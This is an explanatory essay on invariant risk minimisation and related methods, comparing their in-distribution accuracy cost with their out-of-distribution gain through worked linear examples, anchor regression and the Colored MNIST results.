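# In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy when invariant predictors replace empirical risk minimisation

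## What the two accuracies measure and what an invariant predictor gives up

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict a label, such as "cow" or "camel", from an input, such as a photograph. If most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels on sand, a classifier can score well by using only the colour of the ground, but it will then misclassify cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue for a different kind of training, which looks for features whose link to the label stays the same wherever the data come from and drops the rest. Dropping the colour of the ground lowers accuracy on photographs like the training ones, where it helps predict the label. A fair comparison with ordinary training therefore needs two accuracies, one on familiar data and one on unfamiliar data, and the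 method that scores best often differs between them.

### Environments, features and the two accuracies

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, hospital, year or camera. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs and labels. In the cow example, 80% of the cows in the first environment stand on pasture, and 90% in the second, where the photographs come from another country. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that camels stand on sand at the same two rates and that there are as many camels as cows.

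Ground colour is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling and shuffling the data, as is usually done, destroys the evidence of this change. In the pooled data, the ground matches the animal 85% of the time, and nothing shows that this correlation is less reliable than any other.

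A sensitive attribute is a group property, such as race or religion, on which a decision should not depend for moral or legal reasons. Whether a feature is spurious is a statistical question, but a feature can be both sensitive and spurious. For example, if annotators label comments that mention a certain religion as toxic more often in one data source than in another, the mention is also a spurious feature, and a method that drops spurious features may drop it.

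Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, where $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. ERM pools the $n$ training examples and minimises the average loss:

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

This formula does not distinguish stable correlations from unstable ones. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) call this the core vulnerability of ERM.

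In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from an environment not used in training. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. Its ID accuracy is measured on new United Nations documents, and its OOD accuracy on requests from ordinary users, whose sentences are shorter and more colloquial.

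The ID drop is ERM's ID accuracy minus the invariant method's, and the OOD gain is the invariant method's OOD accuracy minus ERM's. Suppose the photographs are blurred, so that the animal's shape identifies it correctly only 80% of the time in every country. An ERM classifier that relies on the ground scores 85% in distribution, and 10% in a new country where only a tenth of the animals stand on their usual ground. An invariant classifier that relies on shape scores 80% in both places. The ID drop is 5 points and the OOD gain is 70 points.

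The theory behind invariant training has a harder target than accuracy in one new country. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor with a low worst-case risk over a large set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of possible environments:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Arjovsky concedes in his thesis that taking the maximum over environments is open to question. A single very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, and someone who knew how likely each environment was might sensibly minimise an average instead. He keeps the maximum because that knowledge is rarely available in usable form.

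### One classifier that is optimal everywhere

To define invariance, Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if one and the same $w$ is optimal in all of them:

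$$R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every environment } e \text{ in } \mathcal{E}.$$

For the squared loss and the cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise), this amounts to requiring that the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$, be the same in every environment where the feature value $h$ occurs. Ground colour fails this condition because the probability of a cow given green ground is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, so the best classifier differs between them. The blurred shape meets it because the corresponding probability is 0.8 in both. The choice of loss matters. If the loss only counted mistakes, "green means cow" would be the best ground-based rule in both environments, and ground colour would count as invariant.

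Invariance alone is cheap, since a representation that maps every photograph to the same value has it too. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk on the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$:

$$\min_{w,\, \Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{v} R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ in each training environment } e.$$

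Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a dummy scalar, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how much a slight rescaling of the output would change the risk in one environment. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling the output separately for each environment would not lower the risk in any of them.

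A model that uses only the ground outputs a score of $+a$ for green and $-a$ for sand, so it gives probability $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ to the animal associated with that ground. If that animal is the right one in a share $q$ of the photographs (the agreement rate), the gradient is $a(\sigma(a) - q)$. ERM on equal amounts of data from both countries gives $\sigma(a) = 0.85$, or $a \approx 1.73$. The gradient is then about $+0.087$ in the country where $q$ is 0.8, because the model is slightly overconfident there, and $-0.087$ in the country where $q$ is 0.9, because it is slightly underconfident. The penalty is the sum of the squared gradients, which is only 0.015. A model that ignores the picture and always gives even odds has zero penalty, but its summed risk is 1.39, compared with 0.85 for the model that uses the ground. So $\lambda$ has to exceed roughly 36 before the model that ignores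 the picture has the lower total of risk and weighted penalty.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between prediction and invariance. At zero, the objective is just the summed risk, which is ERM when the environments are equal in size. At a moderate value, the predictor may still rely on a spurious feature almost as much as it would under ERM, and at a very large value the invariance term dominates training. The penalty is also an imperfect test of invariance because it checks only rescalings of the predictor's output, and Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether some predictors that are not invariant can make both terms of the objective small.

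### Why there is a cost in distribution

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the predictors that a given model can express, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{inv}}$ those among them that satisfy the IRM constraint, and $R(f)$ the risk on the mixture of training environments. ERM searches all of $\mathcal{F}$ and IRM only a part of it, and a minimum over a part cannot lie below the minimum over the whole:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{inv}}} R(f).$$

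Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, make the same point by noting that IRM becomes ERM when it can search the whole class. The inequality also covers IRMv1, since no predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ has a risk below the minimum, however it is found.

This argument relies on assumptions that experiments meet only roughly. It considers risk on the full distribution, as if data were unlimited, and assumes that both methods reach their minimum. When a large network is trained on few examples, ERM partly fits noise. If IRM's penalty happens to limit this overfitting, IRM can score higher on held-out data. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that invariance may sometimes help when data are scarce.

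There is a limit to how far the order can reverse. Ahuja and colleagues cite a standard result for a finite class of $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors with losses of at most $L$. With probability $1-\delta$, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk once the sample exceeds $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$, so IRM can then beat it by at most $\nu$. For a million predictors, $L = 1$ and $\nu = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 56,000 examples. Neural networks have far more than a million possible settings, so I would treat this figure only as an indication for them.

 

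A predictor can also have higher risk than another and still be more accurate. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the logarithmic loss as 0.01 for a confident hit, 0.67 for a hesitant hit, 0.71 for a hesitant mistake and 4.6 for a confident mistake. A predictor that makes two hesitant mistakes has a mean loss of 0.71 and an accuracy of zero, while one that makes a hesitant hit and a confident mistake has a mean loss of about 2.6 and an accuracy of 50%. So an invariant predictor could have higher risk than the ERM solution and still have higher ID accuracy. This cannot happen if the model is flexible enough to reproduce the true probabilities of the labels, because the ERM solution then also makes the fewest possible mistakes.

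The inequality allows an invariant predictor to give up no in-distribution accuracy, as in the cow example taken literally. In clear photographs the shape of the animal identifies it every time. Arjovsky notes in his thesis that with unlimited data ERM would pick the shape over the ground, which is right only 80 or 90% of the time. ERM ends up relying on the ground when data is limited and the network is oversized. Lopez-Paz explains that the network then learns the simple pattern that fits most training photographs and memorises the few that contradict it. For an invariant predictor to have to give up accuracy, there must be something like the blur, so that the invariant feature leaves some uncertainty and the spurious one removes part of it.

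An invariant predictor need not lose accuracy under pure covariate shift either, where environments differ in which inputs occur but the label depends on the full input in the same way everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) concludes that methods which only promote invariance should not be expected to improve on ERM in this case, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimisation and ERM reach the same solution with similar amounts of data. Much of everyday image classification may be like this. Arjovsky and colleagues close their paper with a dialogue in which two students reason that people label pictures in much the same way everywhere, and that this explains why ERM is so good at the task.

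### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

A measured ID cost mixes two things. Let $A_{\text{ERM}}$ be ERM's ID accuracy, $A^*_{\text{inv}}$ that of the best possible invariant predictor, and $A_{\text{IRM}}$ that of the model which training actually produced. Then

$$A_{\text{ERM}} - A_{\text{IRM}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{ERM}} - A^*_{\text{inv}})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(A^*_{\text{inv}} - A_{\text{IRM}})}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

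The unavoidable loss comes from ignoring a feature that helps in the training environments, which any invariant predictor must do. The rest is avoidable and comes from imperfect training. In Arjovsky and colleagues' test with coloured digits, for instance, a perfect invariant model would score 75% in the training environments, and the trained one scored 70.8%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes two causes of avoidable loss. The representation can collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative, or the optimiser can solve the non-convex problem badly. *GRIT* (2025) removes unstable directions from a fixed representation, and it can similarly lose accuracy if it estimates those directions imprecisely and removes useful stable ones too.

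The avoidable term can also be negative. A model trained with too small a $\lambda$ still relies partly on the spurious feature and so beats the best invariant predictor in distribution. A small drop in ID accuracy can therefore mean either that the invariant features are nearly sufficient or that the method did not remove enough of the spurious feature. Outside constructed tasks nobody knows $A^*_{\text{inv}}$, so deciding how much of the drop is avoidable is a matter of judgement. Grunenwald and colleagues found ID drops of 2.2 to 11.7 points in all nine of their text-classification settings and attributed them to the discarded features. Those features probably explain most of the drop, but the accuracies alone cannot rule out an avoidable share.

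### Why no theorem promises a gain elsewhere

No comparable inequality holds for OOD accuracy, because the result depends on the test environment. If the two classifiers for blurred photographs are tested in a country where 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the one that relies on the ground scores 95% and the one that relies on shape still scores 80%. The invariant predictor is then less accurate out of distribution too, by a wider margin than in distribution.

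Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for the squared loss and under certain conditions, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the invariant predictor. Suppose that the labels scatter around the invariant prediction with the same variance $\xi^2$ in every environment, so that its risk is $\xi^2$ everywhere. Suppose also that in one possible environment, the rest of the input gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant features give. For the cows, this would be a place where ground colour is unrelated to the animal. No predictor can have a risk below $\xi^2$ there, so every predictor's worst-case risk is at least $\xi^2$. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so another predictor can still have lower risk in a particular environment, which is what an experiment tests.

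The training data also cannot confirm that the conditions hold, because a feature can be stable across two training environments and fail in a third. In his thesis, Arjovsky bounds the error in a new environment for a predictor that is nearly invariant across all environments, but he states that nobody can verify this premise without further assumptions. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance carries over from the training environments to all others if the training environments are diverse enough and there are more than $d - r + d/r$ of them, for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$. With ten inputs and rank five, that means more than seven environments. They have no such proof for neural networks, although two environments often sufficed in their experiments. Looking back in December 2026, Lopez-Paz calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because training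 supplies only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each. He also acknowledges that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited.

A spurious feature can still be useful after a shift makes it less reliable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study outcomes with an unrecorded cause. In their simulated example, the outcome is $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$, where $C_1$ is hidden, and the measurement $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$ gives indirect information about $C_1$. The variables $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent with variance 1. A predictor that uses only $C_2$ has a mean squared error of 2, and adding $X$ lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise of standard deviation $\delta$ to $X$, the error of a predictor fitted with $X$ before the change becomes $1.5 + \delta^2/4$, while the error of the predictor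 based on $C_2$ stays at 2. Using $X$ therefore reduces the error until $\delta$ reaches about 1.4, and increases it beyond that.

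## A linear regression in which cost and gain can be computed

Linear models like Zuo and Wang's have exact break-even points, and so does the example with which Arjovsky and colleagues open their case for invariance. It consists of three equations, in which each arrow sets the variable on the left from the quantities on the right:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

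$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$, as a doctor might predict a disease from a risk factor and a symptom. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Because $Y$ is a number, mean squared error replaces accuracy. The ID cost is the invariant rule's error minus ERM's in the training environments, and the OOD gain is ERM's error minus the invariant rule's in the test environment.

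### Coefficients and training error

Least squares on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient $\text{Cov}(X_1, Y)/\text{Var}(X_1) = \sigma^2/\sigma^2 = 1$. The prediction is $X_1$, and its error is the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

With both variables, the predictor has two estimates of $Y$. $X_1$ misses it by noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ by independent noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its noise variance:

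$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X_1/\sigma^2 + X_2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2, \qquad \text{with error } \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}.$$

These weights depend on the environment. The weight on $X_2$ is $10/11 \approx 0.909$ in the first and $20/21 \approx 0.952$ in the second. The coefficient in a regression on $X_2$ alone also changes, from 0.952 to 0.976. Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments.

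Arjovsky and colleagues report only the coefficients, so the errors and thresholds that follow are new calculations from their equations. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, a predictor fitted there on both variables has an error of $10/11 \approx 0.91$, while one using $X_1$ alone has an error of 10. The ID cost is 9.09, and the invariant rule's error is eleven times ERM's. Pooling equal amounts of data from both environments changes the ERM predictor little. Its weights become $1/16$ and $15/16$, as if $\sigma^2$ were 15 throughout.

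### Changing the test environment one way at a time

Let the test environment have noise of variance $s$ in the equation for $Y$ and noise of variance $v$ in the equation for $X_2$, and let it add a constant $m$ to $X_2$. The fitted weights $1/11$ and $10/11$ sum to one, so the values of $X_1$ and $Y$ cancel and only the noise and the shift remain in the error:

$$\text{error with both variables} = \frac{s + 100\,(v + m^2)}{121}, \qquad \text{error with } X_1 \text{ alone} = s.$$

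In training, $s = 10$, $v = 1$ and $m = 0$, which gives $110/121 = 10/11$ again. Each threshold follows from changing one quantity and leaving the others at their training values:

- **More noise in $X_2$.** The invariant rule has the lower error if $(10 + 100v)/121 > 10$, so $v$ must exceed 12.
- **A shift in $X_2$.** The condition is $(110 + 100m^2)/121 > 10$, so $m^2$ must exceed 11 and the shift must exceed about 3.3 in either direction.
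- **Less noise in $Y$.** The condition is $(s + 100)/121 > s$, so $s$ must fall below $100/120 \approx 0.83$.

A test environment could also change the strength of the link, so that $X_2 \leftarrow cY + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ with $c \neq 1$. The predictor that uses both variables then has error $(2000(1-c)^2 + 200(1-c) + 110)/121$, and the invariant rule has the lower error when $c$ is below about 0.31 or above about 1.79.

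| Test environment | Error with $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Error with $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.91 | 10 |
| $\sigma^2 = 20$ | 0.99 | 20 |
| $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance of $X_2$ is 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Noise variance of $X_2$ is 25 | 20.7 | 10 |
| $X_2$ shifts by 3 | 8.3 | 10 |
| $X_2$ shifts by 5 | 21.6 | 10 |
| Link to $Y$ halves ($c = 0.5$) | 5.9 | 10 |
| Link to $Y$ reverses ($c = -1$) | 70.3 | 10 |

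Whether these thresholds are high depends on what they are compared with. A shift of 3.3 is more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in $X_2$, but less than the standard deviation of $X_2$ itself, about 4.6. A twelvefold rise in noise variance seems less likely to happen by accident during data collection.

The thresholds also depend on the ID cost. For a predictor fitted at any $\sigma^2$, the same algebra shows that the invariant rule is better when $v + m^2 > \sigma^2 + 2$. If $\sigma^2$ were 0.1, the ID cost would be only 0.009, and the invariant rule would be better at any noise variance $v$ above 2.1. So in this model, the more an unstable feature helps in training, the more it has to deteriorate before dropping it reduces error.

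*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with the same structure that shows the gain when the changes are large. Under training conditions, least squares on a cause and an effect of $Y$ had an error of 2.86, while a method that relied almost entirely on the cause had an error of 4.01. The error of least squares rose to 9.17 when the link to the effect changed sign, and to 13.86 when the link also doubled in strength. The other method's error stayed at about 4.0.

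In a nonlinear version, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on inputs that mix cause and effect. The true causal function has a known error of about 1 under all conditions, so we can split the ID cost into unavoidable and avoidable parts. Under training conditions, ERM had an error of 0.50, and the network with the best worst-case error had an error of 1.46. Of the 0.96 difference, about 0.50 was unavoidable, because the causal function itself has an error of about 1, and the other 0.46 was avoidable. With a weaker penalty the error was 0.84, which is below 1, so that network was still using the effect.

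### The minimax argument for causal predictors

If $X_2$ has to deteriorate so much, why would anyone drop it? The usual answer is a minimax argument, which looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error. It has four premises:

1. The mechanism that produces $Y$ stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues require that the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes be equal in all environments, and that its noise variance stay within a finite range.
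2. The equations for all the other variables may change without limit. For example, a test environment may set $X_2$ to one million regardless of $Y$.
3. The relation between $Y$ and its causes is known for every value that the causes may take.
4. The aim is to make the largest error over all these environments as small as possible.

Suppose a predictor gives $X_2$ a nonzero weight $b$. By the second premise, some environment holds $X_2$ at any given value $x$, and the error grows without bound, like $b^2x^2$, as $x$ grows. So $b$ must be zero to keep the error bounded. Likewise, an environment that holds $X_1$ at $x$ adds $(1-a)^2x^2$ to the error, where $a$ is the weight on $X_1$, so $a$ must be one. This leaves $\hat{Y} = X_1$, whose error never exceeds the largest allowed noise variance. The predictor that uses both variables has an error of about $8 \times 10^{11}$ when $X_2$ is one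 million.

The argument still holds when changes are limited, as long as $X_2$ can become pure noise, as in Ahuja and colleagues' proof. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and Turner, 2015) proved an early version of this result for inputs whose relation to the target is stable across tasks. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) extended it to nonlinear features. Its controllability condition requires that every possible environment can be modified into another possible one where the rest of the input adds no information about the target beyond the invariant feature. For example, a photograph of a dog on grass could be modified to show the same dog in the same light in front of a studio screen.

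The third premise is easy to overlook because the example is linear. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (*A causal framework for distribution generalization*, 2020) show that strong assumptions about the shape of the relation are necessary whenever test inputs fall outside the training range. Using the whole of a stable subset of inputs also need not be best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition on the causal graph under which it is, and compares the worst-case errors of smaller subsets when that condition fails.

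The main objection concerns the second premise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, observe that in practice "perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large", so a predictor that guards against all of them gives up accuracy for protection it does not need. Koyama and Yamaguchi concede that in their own example, if photographers found animals only in their natural habitats, the background would stay informative and a predictor based on appearance alone would not be optimal. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, note that ignoring the background in photographs of cows and camels may reduce accuracy wherever more than half of the animals appear on their usual terrain. Experiments on census, health and education tables suggest that real shifts can be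 this mild.

The first premise can fail too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulate a shift in an unobserved variable that affects both the input and $Y$. The true causal coefficient then predicts worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift they plot. I think the minimax argument is mathematically sound, but it only supports dropping a feature when changes to that feature could plausibly be large and would not alter the mechanism behind $Y$.

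### Giving up only part of an unstable feature

Someone who can put a limit on the shift can use a compromise between the two predictors. Suppose $X_2$ will shift by at most $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$, the point at which both predictors have an error of 10. At that limit the shift adds $11b^2$ to the error, as an extra noise variance of 11 would. The weights that minimise the worst-case error therefore come from treating the noise variance of $X_2$ as 12, which gives $12/22$ for $X_1$ and $10/22$ for $X_2$. This compromise has an error of 3.2 without a shift and 5.5 at the limit. It has a lower error than both other predictors for shifts between about 1.9 and 5.7.

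Anchor regression finds such compromises from data. It needs an anchor $A$, which is a recorded variable, such as the experimental batch or the time period, that influences the system without being influenced by it. Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that a linear regression on $A$ explains. The method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\text{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

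The first term is the part of the squared error unrelated to the anchor, and the second is the part that varies with it. At $\gamma = 1$ their sum is the ordinary least squares objective. Larger values of $\gamma$ put a heavier penalty on errors that vary with the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove for linear models that this objective equals the worst-case error over shifts of bounded size in the directions in which the anchor moves the data, where the bound grows with $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

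In their worked example, $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a hidden variable $H$ distorts the relation between $X$ and $Y$:

$$X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, least squares gives $5/3$ because $X$ also carries information about $H$, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives $9/7$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the errors when a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$. Working them out from the equations gives

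$$\underbrace{5}_{\text{causal}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{29 + 4t^2}{9}}_{\text{least squares}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{197 + 4t^2}{49}}_{\text{anchor regression, } \gamma = 5}.$$

Under training conditions, where $t^2 = 1$, the error is 3.7 for least squares, 4.1 for anchor regression and 5 for the causal coefficient. Of the three, least squares is best for shifts up to about 1.5, anchor regression from there to about 3.5, and the causal coefficient beyond that.

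Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of changes that appear in the training data. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, where the anchor moved the unstable variable only slightly, anchor regression cut the worst-case error from 13.9 to 6.6, still well above the causal rule's 4.0.

Pooled least squares and anchor regression were also used to predict the activity of one human gene from nine others, and were tested on cells in which experimenters had suppressed a gene other than these ten. With ten kinds of intervention in the training data, the worst-case error was 0.82 for pooled least squares and 0.76 for anchor regression. This comparison favours robust methods, because the test set consisted of the 50 interventions on which ordinary least squares did worst, and each method used the setting that did best on the test data.

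Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use the difference between two environments in place of an anchor, and again obtain a path from pooled least squares to a limiting predictor. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, that path leads away from the invariant rule. The limiting weights solve $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$ and $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, which gives $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, so the predictor uses $X_2$ alone. Only $\sigma^2$ differs between the training environments, and $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is, so this predictor makes sense given the training data. But it offers no protection if the equation for $X_2$ changes. Berarducci and colleagues distinguish robustness from causality for this reason. Their condition for a causal reading fails here because the average product of $X_2$ and $Y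 - X_1$ is $\sigma^2$, which differs between the environments.

Another way to relax the requirement is partial invariance, which divides the environments into groups of similar ones and applies IRM within each group. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) modifies the regression so that $Y \leftarrow X_1 + P X_2 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$, where $X_2$ is now a second cause whose influence $P$ varies between groups. The effect is now a third variable, $X_3 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$.

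A rule that is invariant across all groups can use only $X_1$. If $P$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $\sigma^2 = 10$, its error is $10P^2 + 10$, which is 20, 50 or 100 respectively. A rule that is invariant only within each group can also use $X_2$, which reduces the error to 10. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) notes that this rule still discards $X_3$. Using it requires knowing which group a new environment belongs to.

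### When training environments reveal the invariant rule

So far the invariant rule has been known in advance. In practice a method has to find it, and in the original example two environments are enough. For a linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the IRM constraint says that rescaling the prediction must not lower the error in any training environment. Written out, this is

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

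With one environment, an ellipse of weights satisfies this equation, including ERM's. With two different values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. The solution with $a = 0$ always predicts zero and has the higher error, so the remaining predictor is $X_1$. With ERM's pooled weights, however, the expression differs from zero by only 0.29 in each environment, although the terms that should cancel are about 19 in one and 39 in the other. With little data, sampling noise could hide a difference this small.

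IRM needs more training environments when there are more unstable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification with invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, whose averages for each label vary between environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and there are $E$ training environments, the IRM solution is the best invariant predictor when $E > d_e$, except in degenerate cases. When $E \le d_e$ and the averages are linearly independent, the solution relies on environmental features.

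For example, suppose two environmental features have averages of $(2, 1)$ for the positive label in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other, with opposite averages for the negative label and noise of variance 1. Each feature's average changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both, so it looks invariant. If the labels are equally common, the sum classifies about 98% of training examples correctly. An invariant feature with an average of 1 and the same noise classifies only 84% correctly, so the wrong feature has lower risk. If the averages in a new environment are $(-2, -1)$, the accuracy of the sum falls to about 2%. A third training environment with averages of $(1, 1)$ would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its average there would be 2.

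For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can appear invariant without being so. They construct one that follows the invariant rule in a region close to the training environments and the ERM rule everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features and a suitably chosen region, less than one training example in ten trillion falls outside it by their formula, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from training, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly all examples, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough it is almost always wrong. A small penalty on the training data therefore does not guarantee invariance elsewhere, although this existence proof does not show that training a neural network would produce such a predictor.

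Even when the data determine the invariant rule, finding it may take too much computation. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether two environments share any useful invariant linear predictor is NP-hard, even with all variances and covariances known exactly, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P equals NP. They propose penalising each variable by how much it makes predictions vary between environments. This penalty gives another path from pooled least squares to the causal solution and can be computed efficiently if the variables have enough structure.

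In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion for learning from samples. They hide one invariant predictive direction among many features and add a spurious feature whose relationship to the label varies between environments. An exhaustive search finds this direction from a moderate number of samples, but any efficient algorithm that did so would also solve a sparse recovery problem they assume is hard. This worst-case result needs only two environments, but the assumption does not follow from established hardness results.

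Zhou and colleagues also identify easier cases, for example when only the spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments. How much the environments differ matters more than how many there are. In one class of linear models, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of samples needed. In their synthetic tests, increasing this difference sixfold raised the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as many samples raised it from 70% to 100%.

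## Coloured digits, where the cost is set by construction

Arjovsky and colleagues' second test uses images and neural networks, but its construction still determines the best possible scores. The test, Colored MNIST, modifies MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and colour is the spurious feature.

### Building the data and finding the ceilings

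Each image goes through four steps:

1. The digits 0 to 4 receive the preliminary label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. With probability 0.25 the label flips. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. A colour code copies the final label and then flips with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.
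4. Images with code 1 turn red, and the others turn green.

The agreement rate $q$ is therefore 0.8 and 0.9 in the two training environments and 0.1 in the test environment, where the meaning of the colours is nearly reversed. The label noise, like the blur in the photographs of cows and camels, limits how well shape can predict the label. Shape gives at most 75% accuracy in every environment, while colour, which is assigned from the label after the flip, is more accurate in training.

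The two training environments are equally large, so colour predicts the correct label in 85% of the training data. A classifier that follows colour scores 85% in distribution and 10% in the test environment. One that follows shape scores 75% in both. A perfect invariant predictor follows shape, so it scores 10 points lower than the colour classifier in distribution and 65 points higher out of distribution.

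Combining shape and colour does not raise the best ID accuracy above 85%. Given the label, the two features err independently. Colour is right and shape wrong in $0.85 \times 0.25 = 21.25\%$ of the training data, and shape is right and colour wrong in $0.15 \times 0.75 = 11.25\%$. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of disagreements, so the best predictor follows colour when the features disagree and follows both when they agree. Knowing the environment would not help, since colour is right in 57% of the disagreements in the first environment and 75% in the second.

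Using shape as well as colour improves the predicted probabilities. The label matches the colour with probability 0.94 when shape agrees with colour and 0.65 when it does not, so a model that uses both has a cross-entropy of 0.35, compared with 0.42 for colour alone. ERM can therefore lower its training loss by learning some shape, even though its best possible accuracy stays the same.

### What the networks scored

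Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and reported these accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey-scale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |

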